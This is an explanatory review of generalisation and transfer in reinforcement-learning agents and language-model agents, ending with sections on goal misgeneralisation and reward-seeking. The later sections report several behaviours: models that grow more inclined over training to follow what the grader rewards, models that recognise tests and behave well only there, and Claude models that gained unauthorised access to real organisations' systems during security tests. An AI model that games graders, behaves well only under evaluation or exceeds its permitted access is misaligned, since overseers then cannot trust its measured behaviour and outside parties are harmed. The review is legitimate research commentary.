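Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where completing one level led to the next, as in many commercial games. The agents got through the first several levels in most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use. Training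 on more levels sometimes raised even the training score, probably because easy levels taught skills that helped with hard ones.

Recent work has improved generalisation without adding training levels. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) reports that agents do better on unseen Procgen levels when they receive sharper images, up to 112 by 112 pixels instead of the original 64 by 64. In a small grid world, *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained several new networks to imitate a trained agent in a wide variety of situations from its training levels. Together, the new networks generalised significantly better than the original agent. The gap in the older experiments therefore came from the networks, the images and the training method as well as the lack of levels.

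All these agents started as untrained networks that had to learn what a wall or an enemy looks like, so the number of levels they needed is a poor guide to how many websites a pretrained language model would need.

### Atari agents that fail when the game gets easier

If an agent does worse in an altered game, the alteration may have made the game harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ruled this out by making old Atari games easier or changing only their appearance. They did this by changing values in the games' memory while the games ran. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one altered version all the cars stand still.

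An agent trained to play Pong can learn to position its paddle by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle and the ball are at nearly the same height. In the altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. The agent's score drops, though the change should make no difference to a player watching the ball. Common methods for showing which parts of the image influence a network do not reveal the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

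Blüml and colleagues compared agents and people on 15 games, each altered in one way. People improved on 13 and did worse on two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The agents' scores dropped on most games, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard image-based agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents. Blüml and colleagues chose alterations on which most agents did worse, so failures are more common in these 15 games than they would be under random changes. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with each altered game, while the agents could not update their networks. The people were beginners who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes, so some of their improvement may have come from further practice. These differences do not explain why an agent with the equivalent of 39 days of continuous play cannot cross an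 empty road.

The failures varied in severity. IMPALA still averaged above expert human level across a broader set of 17 altered games, because it had started so far ahead. Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image coped well with changes of colour. One such agent, which follows simple rules, lost less than 30% of its score on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops, so recognising the objects solves only part of the problem.

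Although the study is recent, most of its agents learned a single game from scratch using training methods published between 2015 and 2018. Its results are good evidence about that kind of training but weaker evidence about agents built on large pretrained models.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Programs such as KataGo learn the board game Go by playing against themselves, and they play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program, the *adversary*, trained solely to beat KataGo. The rules and board were the same as in KataGo's training, so only the opponent was new.

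In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late. The adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Yet the trick is simple enough that a beginner can defend against it once it is explained.

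Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing the weakness:

- **Practice on known examples.** KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions with such rings. The new version never lost to the original adversary. After further training, the adversary won 92% of games again, using 8% as much computing power as the defence.
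- **Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. A new adversary with less than 5% of the final KataGo's training still beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, which is well above superhuman strength. It became less effective when KataGo searched more.
- **A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, a network design unlike KataGo's. It also lost to ring attacks.

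Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since the network design does not seem to be. A program that plays only equally strong copies of itself may never face an opponent that deliberately builds such a ring, so a faulty rule for judging whether a group is safe does not lose it games. The defences then taught it to handle particular rings. People found the later variants about as easy to handle as the first, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned about one to the others.

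OpenAI Five trained by self-play too, with 20% of its games against older versions of itself so that it would not forget how to beat other styles. OpenAI also randomised the heroes' starting strength and the items they bought. These measures may have helped it against the public, but the Go results show that a high win rate proves little about the worst case. KataGo's weakness was not apparent from its record against ordinary opponents, and an adversary that trains against a fixed copy of a program searches much more thoroughly than people can in four days. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier agent for one-on-one Dota.

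### Why the best policy in training can be wrong at test time

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that part of this problem is specific to reinforcement learning. A limited set of training levels is consistent with many ideas of how the remaining levels work. An agent in a new level is therefore uncertain about which environment it faces, even if the screen shows everything that matters.

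The main example is a game in which the agent guesses the item of clothing in a picture. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0, and each wrong guess gives a reward of -1 and lets the agent guess again. The picture fully determines the answer, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the best policy always gives the correct label at once. An agent can do this for every training picture by memorising their labels.

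Now suppose the agent gets a new picture. Judging by what it has learned, the item is a coat with a probability of 50%, a shirt with 30% and a dress with 20%, and the game allows 20 guesses. Three strategies that are equally good in training then give very different results:

| Strategy | Average cost on training pictures | Average cost on the new picture |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the likeliest item | 0 | 10 |
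| Guess at random each time, with the best fixed odds | 0 | 1.9 |
| Name the likeliest item, then the next, and so on | 0 | 0.7 |

The first strategy loses 10 points on average because half the time the agent says "coat" 20 times in a row. Process of elimination loses nothing if the item is a coat, 1 point if it is a shirt and 2 if it is a dress, for an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, but the agent has to remember its earlier guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with the odds of each guess proportional to the square root of its probability. Here that means saying "coat" about 42% of the time, "shirt" 32% and "dress" 26%.

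When Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on this game with a standard algorithm, it learned the first strategy and repeated its wrong guesses. Training did not discourage this, because the agent no longer made wrong guesses during training.

Training can even penalise the strategy that would work better in a new environment. In another of their examples, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. After enough practice in the training zoos, it reads their maps perfectly, so looking through windows only lowers its score. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through windows is the better policy for an unknown zoo, even though it is not the best policy for any particular zoo.

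Ghosh and colleagues express this as a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the environment. They call it the *epistemic POMDP*, because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge and not from its sensors. A policy's expected return in a new environment is:

```
J_test(π) = E[ J_M(π) ],  with M drawn from P(M | D)
```

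Here D is everything the agent could learn from the training levels, M is one environment consistent with D, and P(M | D) is the probability of that environment given D. The formula has the same form as the domain randomisation objective, except that justified beliefs about the environment replace the ranges a designer chooses. This may help explain why randomisation and memory worked so well together on OpenAI's robot hand.

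Even with memory, the agents in Cobbe and colleagues' mazes overfitted strongly. This theory would predict that result if the agents could memorise the training mazes instead of learning to explore.

To approximate the ideal policy, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different random selections of the same 200 Procgen levels. They trained each policy to earn reward on its own selection, with a penalty for differing from the group. They then combined the four into a final policy that kept any action to which at least one of them gave a high probability. On new levels, the combined policy did clearly better than a standard agent in three of four games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels to train on, the standard agent's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started from, while the combined policy avoided this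 decline.

The theory covers only some of the failures in this section. Process of elimination helps if the agent survives its first mistake, but in CoinRun a single collision ends the level, so there the agent needs to recognise obstacles better. The formula also averages over the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by likelihood, whereas an adversarial attack on a Go agent searches for the most damaging opponent, however unlikely it was to appear.

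### Language-model agents that repeat a failed plan

Recent studies have found similar behaviour in agents based on language models. *Align While Search* (2025) trained such agents to imitate expert searches for objects in simulated rooms, then tested them in rooms with a similar layout but different object locations. In more than half of the failures, the agent followed a search route like those from its training instead of adapting to what it found. The agents learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, so rewards cannot be the only cause of this behaviour.

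*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) examined reinforcement learning with two measures: how often the agent's single most likely attempt succeeds, and how often at least one of several attempts does. The two measures diverged in environments unlike anything in the model's pretraining, where training strengthened one narrow way of solving the task without making the agent better at finding others. Training does not always cause this narrowing, since success over several attempts rose greatly in WebShop and in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

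Some agents also rely on what they think they know when they could check, like the zookeeper with its map. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) lists this as one of eight common types of error, in which the agent makes an unsupported guess instead of looking up the answer with its tools. In the picture game, the agent found out immediately that its guess was wrong. If an agent invents a calendar identifier or a price, it may get no such signal, and then having learned to change its answer after a failure would not help.

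## Transfer between domains and the role of pretraining

Practice in one domain helps in another only if the two share something the trained network can use. They can share inputs (what the agent observes), actions, knowledge of how things work, or strategy, such as checking a result before moving on. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of Dota 2 play did almost nothing to prepare it for office work, because the two domains have so little of this in common.

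| | OpenAI Five in Dota 2 | An agent doing office work |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | About 16,000 numbers per step, such as a hero's health | Screenshots, web pages, documents |
| Actions | Game commands, such as attacking a unit | Clicks, typed text, calls to software tools |
| Knowledge | What each hero, spell and item does | What an invoice or a deadline is |
| Strategy | When to attack, retreat or save gold | What to do first, when to check or ask |

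OpenAI Five learned when to save gold for a better item, which has something in common with keeping to a budget. Strategy of this kind looks like the best candidate for transfer, but the agent learned it only in terms of its own inputs, each with a fixed place in the network and a fixed meaning. A screenshot of 1280 by 800 pixels contains about three million numbers, and the network has no inputs for them. OpenAI could have added new inputs by surgery, but the agent would still have had to learn what an invoice looks like before what it had learned about saving could help.

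Shared inputs and actions are not enough for transfer between domains. In tests by Blüml and colleagues, agents did badly at altered Atari games that had the same screen and controls as the originals.

### Universe and World of Bits

In December 2016, OpenAI released *Universe* (2016), a software platform meant to give agents one set of inputs and actions for every task. An agent saw the pixels of a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. The platform came with about a thousand environments, most of them simple browser games, and also 80 small browser tasks, which ranged from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI wanted a single agent to use its experience in some of these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. On launch day, OpenAI's Jack Clark (2016), in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, called environments and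 computation, rather than fixed datasets, the new strategic battleground of AI.

The main obstacle, OpenAI acknowledged, was that its agents started from scratch on every task and had to "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" before they learned to repeat whatever earned a reward. OpenAI hoped that a wide range of tasks would let an agent build up reusable knowledge of the world.

The early successes were in fast, simple games. After an hour of training, one agent scored 17 out of 21 at Pong, while human players scored only −11 at the same speed. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. On some browser tasks it struggled to find the right actions by exploring, although agents that imitated human demonstrations could solve them. In all these cases, the agents learned each task separately, without using experience from other tasks.

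Only 100 of the 1,000 browser games had a reward function, which usually worked by reading the score off the screen. That method doesn't transfer to most office work, which has no on-screen score.

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, moved from games to websites. They paid people online to write questions and to demonstrate, with mouse and keyboard, how to find the answers on real sites. They stored the sites' responses so that agents could practise on an offline approximation of the sites. Agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning completed a range of the tasks. But *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) points out that a single mistake can ruin an attempt to book a flight or answer an email, and that an agent that never finds a successful sequence of actions stops learning. *AgentStudio*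 (2024) describes web agents of that period as struggling to generalise beyond their training environments.

### Karpathy's diagnosis

Andrej Karpathy worked on both projects and looked back on them in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the field's years of training agents on games "a misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. He had wanted something more like an accountant and did not see how games would lead to one. But he thinks his own web agents came "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses a huge amount of computing power and learns nothing. In his view, the field first needed networks with the knowledge that language models now get from pretraining.

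Suppose filling in a form takes five correct actions in a row, and the agent has 100 possible actions at each step. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 10 billion attempts. A thousand copies of it, each making one attempt per second, would need almost four months on average for one success. A model that already picks the right action half the time at each step succeeds on average once in 32 attempts.

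Many current training methods compare several attempts at the same task and learn from the differences. If every attempt gets the same reward, there is nothing to learn from. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give the probability of this for G attempts that each succeed with probability q:

```
P(no signal) = q^G + (1 − q)^G
```

An agent with a success rate of 1 in 32 can learn something from about 22% of groups of eight attempts. For the random agent, the figure is less than one in a billion.

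OpenAI's 2016 results support Karpathy on this point, because imitation solved browser tasks on which exploration had failed. The tasks could therefore be done through the interface, but the agents had lacked a starting policy good enough to earn some reward. Still, "misstep" is a harsher judgement than the evidence requires, because although training on games was a poor way to build an agent that can do accounting, OpenAI reused its Dota training code for the robot hand.

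Patel raised an objection he attributed to the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton: animals learn from raw experience without first training on internet text, so perhaps AI agents should too. Karpathy replied that animals do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it cannot have learned by trial and error, so the ability must have evolved. He described pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. This is a good argument that agents need some prior knowledge, but it does not settle whether text is the best source.

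### What pretraining provides

Pretraining trains a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, before any reinforcement learning. It changes each row of the comparison between Dota and office work. A language model takes in and produces text, so web pages, spreadsheets and descriptions of games all reach it in the same form, and models that accept images can also use screenshots. The model also starts reinforcement learning with a lot of knowledge. Its pretraining documents describe restaurants and reservations, so it doesn't have to learn what the "party size" field is for through repeated failed bookings.

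A language model can also follow instructions, and developers strengthen this ability with further training. OpenAI Five had one goal, set by its reward, and no one could tell it to do something else. In Universe, a new task needed a new reward and more training. A language model can attempt a task it has never practised because the request describes the goal.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) shows how much pretraining alone can achieve. It tested small models on MiniWoB, a later version of the browser tasks from World of Bits, with 125 types of task. Before any web training in the study, Qwen3.5-9B solved 63.2% of the tasks, while a version with 2 billion parameters instead of 9 billion solved only 11.8%. MiniWoB has been public for years, so some of its material may have been in the models' training data, but the contrast with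 agents that had to find every button by chance is still large.

Karpathy distinguishes the facts a model learns in pretraining from the general problem-solving methods it learns there. He suspects models rely too much on the facts, and says agents do poorly when a situation departs from what exists on the internet. If he is right, reinforcement learning should transfer well to subjects that pretraining covered heavily and badly to the rest.

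### From mathematics to other kinds of reasoning

For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues built a dataset called Guru with six kinds of problem, trained models on 3,000 examples of one kind at a time, and tested them on all six. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on something else. They improved little at logic puzzles, predicting the output of programs, and questions about tables unless trained on those problems directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three kinds are common in pretraining data and the other three are rare, though they did not measure this.

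The largest difference was on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru scored 39.4%. Three models that other groups trained from the same starting point, mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less. Partly correct answers earn credit, so scores that low may reflect frequent failures to answer in the required form as well as poor reasoning.

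Training on harder problems can also narrow what a model learns. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture, the score on a competition test was 21.7% rather than 15.8%, but the score on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks, was 73.1% rather than 82.3%. Training on all six domains together did about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

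Transfer also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics. One learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers, and the other imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. They scored similarly on a standard mathematics test, at 87.8% and 85.0%. On a test of following instructions, the reinforcement version stayed at about 70%, while the imitation version fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives sometimes, and Huan and colleagues found that it changed the model's word choices much less than imitation did.

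Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average score on four tests of other kinds of reasoning from about 30% to 51%. Two thirds of that gain came from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Models trained by imitation improved just as much on ACPBench, which suggests that the original model could often do more than its answers showed. On the other three tests, the average rose by 9.5 points. The science score rose the most, from 42.6% to 57.7%, and the programming score rose from 29.7% to 40.6%.

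A model that learns to format its answers correctly can appear to have learned to reason. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on finding counterexamples raised a small model's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test from 13% to 65%. Its score on GSM8K, another mathematics test, rose only from 83% to 88%. The GSM8K gain is the better guide to how much reasoning carried over, because the model already formatted its answers properly on that test. The model also had less room to improve there, and the training removed more than a quarter of its remaining errors.

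Transfer also depends on direction. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on mathematics with training on ordinary chat requests, where a second model scores the answers. Chat training improved mathematics and code nearly as much as mathematics training did. But open-ended tasks such as writing improved fully only with open-ended requests and a model that could judge the answers. Much office work is open-ended, so a developer cannot rely on problems with a single correct answer to train an agent for it.

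### From one agent environment to another

Transfer is harder for agents than for models that answer a single question, because a new environment can change what agents observe and which actions they can take. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* trained a 7-billion-parameter model in one of five text environments at a time and tested it in all five.

| Training environment | Gain there (points) | Average gain in the other four |
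|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the agents gained 41.5 points in the environments they were trained in and 3.4 points in others, so about 8% of the improvement carried over. Transfer was far stronger within a single environment. Training on only the easy shopping tasks raised success on the hard ones by 60 points.

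Transfer varied widely between pairs of environments, which the averages do not show. Practice with a search engine raised the shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%, perhaps because finding a product also depends on good search terms. Practice in the shop raised the search score by only 2 points. Training in BabyAI cut the shopping score to 10.3%. The agent may have come to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI gives at every step, which the shop does not provide. The experiment did not isolate this cause.

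Developers can improve transfer by choosing or changing the training environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents generalised better after training in environments that provided a lot of information in each observation and required complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant content to the observations also helped, much as random lighting helped the camera system of OpenAI's robot hand.

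Web skills seem to carry over better between real kinds of software than between these five small environments. Lù and Reddy used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, training Qwen3.5-9B on 2,322 successful runs by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the sites of WebArena. Success on new WebArena tasks rose from 31.0% to 41.5%. On WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow, it rose from 33.3% to 51.5%, although the agent had never trained on that software. Lù and Reddy credit general skills that simple tasks on both platforms require, such as filling in forms, reading tables and finding the right menu. On a harder version of WorkArena that combines several such steps, success rose only from 2.2% to 9.7%, because the agent had learned the individual steps much better than how to combine them.

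The broadest recent gains come from a much larger model. Mehta and colleagues, who work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. Its score rose on all six outside tests they tried:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in existing software) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (adding features) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
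| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (building whole systems over hours) | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The last row shows a rise from one task to five out of 20, and the exact size of that gain is uncertain because the sample is small. But the training included no projects of that length, and in two of the tests the agent ran in software it had not trained with.

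The model seems to have learned work habits more than new facts about programming. Mehta and colleagues describe what transferred as "a way of finishing work". Before training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the required checks. The untrained model would miss one requirement, test only cases that its code already handled, or break something that used to work. The reward discouraged this by giving credit for each requirement met, but none if any existing function broke. On the tasks it newly solved, the trained model covered the full request and checked its work against that request instead of its own code.

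Such a habit counts as strategy in the Dota comparison, and it should be useful outside programming. In the opposite direction, the same group reports that training another model on long office tasks, none of which involved programming, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. The gain is modest, but it came from training in a different domain. OpenAI Five could not have made such a transfer because its strategy was tied to the inputs of one game.

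### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence, views such gains less favourably. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He likened them to a competitive programming student who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a student who also does well but has practised for only 100 hours.

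He also offered an explanation for why models score well on tests and then make basic mistakes. Developers choose the environments for reinforcement learning, and they may choose ones that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. If skills transfer poorly, test scores will rise much faster than general ability.

Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people an advantage over models in sight and movement, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people are better at learning. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever answered only that some people have "it". The analogy is weak here, because a student brings years of other experience to the subject.

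The gains on unseen tests show that some skill carries over, but they do not refute Sutskever, whose claim compares models with how much a person would carry over from the same practice. Mehta and colleagues' model made about 14,000 attempts at its training tasks. A programmer would probably need far fewer to learn to rerun the old tests before submitting a change. None of these transfer studies trained people alongside the models, so they cannot provide that comparison.

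An experiment could test Sutskever's claim that models generalize worse than people. Researchers would invent two office programs with unfamiliar rules, so that neither people nor models could rely on what they had read. Both groups would practise on one program for the same number of tasks and then switch to the other. If models kept as large a share of their improvement as people did, the claim would be wrong for this kind of work. If people kept, for example, half and models kept 8%, it would be right, even if the models' final scores were higher.

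His suspicion about tests leads to a different prediction, that gains should shrink on tests the developers could not have known about. The evidence so far is against a strong version of this prediction. DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the two newest versions of Terminal-Bench came out after Mehta and colleagues collected their training tasks, and gains on them were no smaller overall than on the two older tests. But the training tasks had the same general format as several of these tests, so this is better evidence about new tasks than about new kinds of work.

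Reinforcement learning can add a skill or make an existing one more reliable, and giving the original model many attempts at each problem can help distinguish the two. Cheng and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, their original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, so training had mostly made good answers more frequent. On zebra puzzles, the trained models solved problems that the originals did not. If most of the broad gains are like the mathematics result, they depend on what pretraining covered and should be much smaller on a company's private software. The improvement on ServiceNow does not test this prediction, because the public web has extensive documentation for ServiceNow.

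## Unintended goals and mistaken beliefs about what is real

An agent can fail in a new environment even if all its skills transfer. Suppose a booking agent trains on copies of restaurant booking sites where the restaurant the user wants is always the first search result. The agent may learn to book the first result. On a live site that lists a sponsored restaurant first, it would then close the cookie notice, enter the right date and party size, and book a table at the wrong restaurant. A less skilled agent that got stuck at the cookie notice would do less harm, because it wouldn't book anything.

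*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It can happen even when the verifier works properly, as in the restaurant example, where the verifier's verdicts were correct in every training episode.

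### The moved coin

In the game CoinRun, an agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always against the wall at the far right, then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

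An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it by accident, so its score is easy to mistake for partial success. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

That agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, far more than an agent needs to become good at new CoinRun levels. The variety taught it to handle new obstacles but could not teach it to look for the coin, because the coin's position never varied. Let R be the real reward, for touching the coin, and R_end an imaginary reward of the same size for reaching the end of the level. Then:

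```
R(τ) = R_end(τ)   for every training episode τ
```

Every policy therefore has the same average return under both rewards, and reinforcement learning would adjust the network the same way for either. The goal the agent ends up with depends on what the network learns most easily. For example, an agent can learn to move right without learning what a coin looks like. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that rely on simpler features or give reward more often than the intended goal.

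When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. If an agent that always runs to the end finds about 55% of those coins by accident, it loses less than 1% of the available reward by ignoring them. This small loss was evidently enough for training to favour the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

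Such a small change may not be enough. In a maze game where agents had learned to look for cheese in the top right corner, they kept using its location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had established whether the colour or the shape mattered, and a designer who had not thought of red lines would have had no reason to vary the line's colour.

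Calling any of this a "goal" requires some care. Langosco and colleagues say that a policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

```
p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)
```

The term p_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour if the policy is pursuing some reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions. The term p_device is the probability of the same behaviour if the policy is an arbitrary one that pursues no goal. Both could be calculated only in a small grid world. The same behaviour can also fit several goals. The CoinRun agents, for example, might have been trying to reach the wall rather than to move right, though further experiments suggested that their goal was to move right.

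IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* similarly warns that language models can pick up hidden correlations in a training environment even if the reward is correct.

### Seeking reward

A designer who suspects an agent is running to the end of the level can move the coin. That remedy does not work if the agent's unintended goal is to satisfy the *grader*, the verifier or whatever else scores its work. A model that infers what the grader rewards will do well in every training environment, including any the designer adds to correct it.

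A *reward-seeking* agent reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which an agent can do without thinking about reward at all. A reward-seeker may decide against cheating on a programming test because the grader would probably detect it, in which case it behaves as intended for the wrong reason.

Good behaviour looks the same whether or not a model is trying to please the grader, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that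 they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model doesn't care about the grader, its two copies should not both follow the grader's preference.

Højmark and colleagues tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run, which had included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
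|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests on topics such as code style, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

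The result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results could be right. But the evidence for growth during training still comes mainly from one run at one company.

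### Why varied training may spread unwanted aims

Training on many environments helps skills transfer, and it may favour reward-seeking for the same reason. Suppose a share x of a model's training attempts involve reasoning about the grader. Those attempts earn r_seek on average and the others earn r_other. A standard equation from population genetics then describes how x changes:

```
dx/dt = k · x · (1 − x) · (r_seek − r_other)
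```

The constant k sets the speed of learning. Reasoning about the grader spreads if it gets more reward than the alternatives, but slowly at first if it is rare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used such an equation to predict how a model's behaviour would change. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its reward advantage together gave better predictions than its frequency alone.

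The forum post *Physics of RL* extends the equation to many environments. In each one, the model can learn either a local skill that works only there or reward-seeking, a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. Suppose the model gets 100,000 attempts in total. Across 10 environments, that is 10,000 attempts at each, which is plenty to perfect a local skill, but across 10,000 environments it is only 10. Reward-seeking can improve in all of them if what the model learns in one carries over to the others. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking became dominant when there was enough variety, even if it was very rare at the start.

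Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework for explaining why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The o3 experiment does not test this prediction because it compared different amounts of training, not different degrees of variety.

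There are good reasons to doubt that training will favour reward-seeking in particular. The simulations assume that it has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. They also treat reward-seeking and local skills as separate. One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that reasoning about the grader may be useless without the local skill, in which case a model would do better to work on the skill. Another noted that arithmetic is also useful across many environments but isn't reward-seeking. Checking finished work against the request is another such strategy, and a coding model appears to have carried that habit over to unfamiliar tests. Training in varied environments favours general strategies of all kinds, so a developer who adds environments to improve transfer also has to check which strategies the model is learning.

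### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. If it misbehaves in a share m of real cases, recognises a test with probability q and then always behaves well, the test will show:

```
measured misbehaviour = (1 − q) · m
```

With m at 20% and q at 90%, the measured rate is 2%. This performance gap can arise even if the copy is accurate in every way that affects the task. An invented company name or an implausibly tidy inbox doesn't change how hard the work is, but it can reveal that nobody real is involved.

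Højmark and colleagues found examples of models treating their questions as tests. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the choice between the user's preferred code style and the grader's as a test, and chose the user's. The researchers selected such transcripts as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often this happens. Partly because of this risk, they taught models about the grader through documents instead of stating its preferences in the request.

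### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

In 2026, several agents appeared to make the opposite error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In all four, the instructions described a fictional target and stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

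Anthropic first regarded the cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. It revised that view in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

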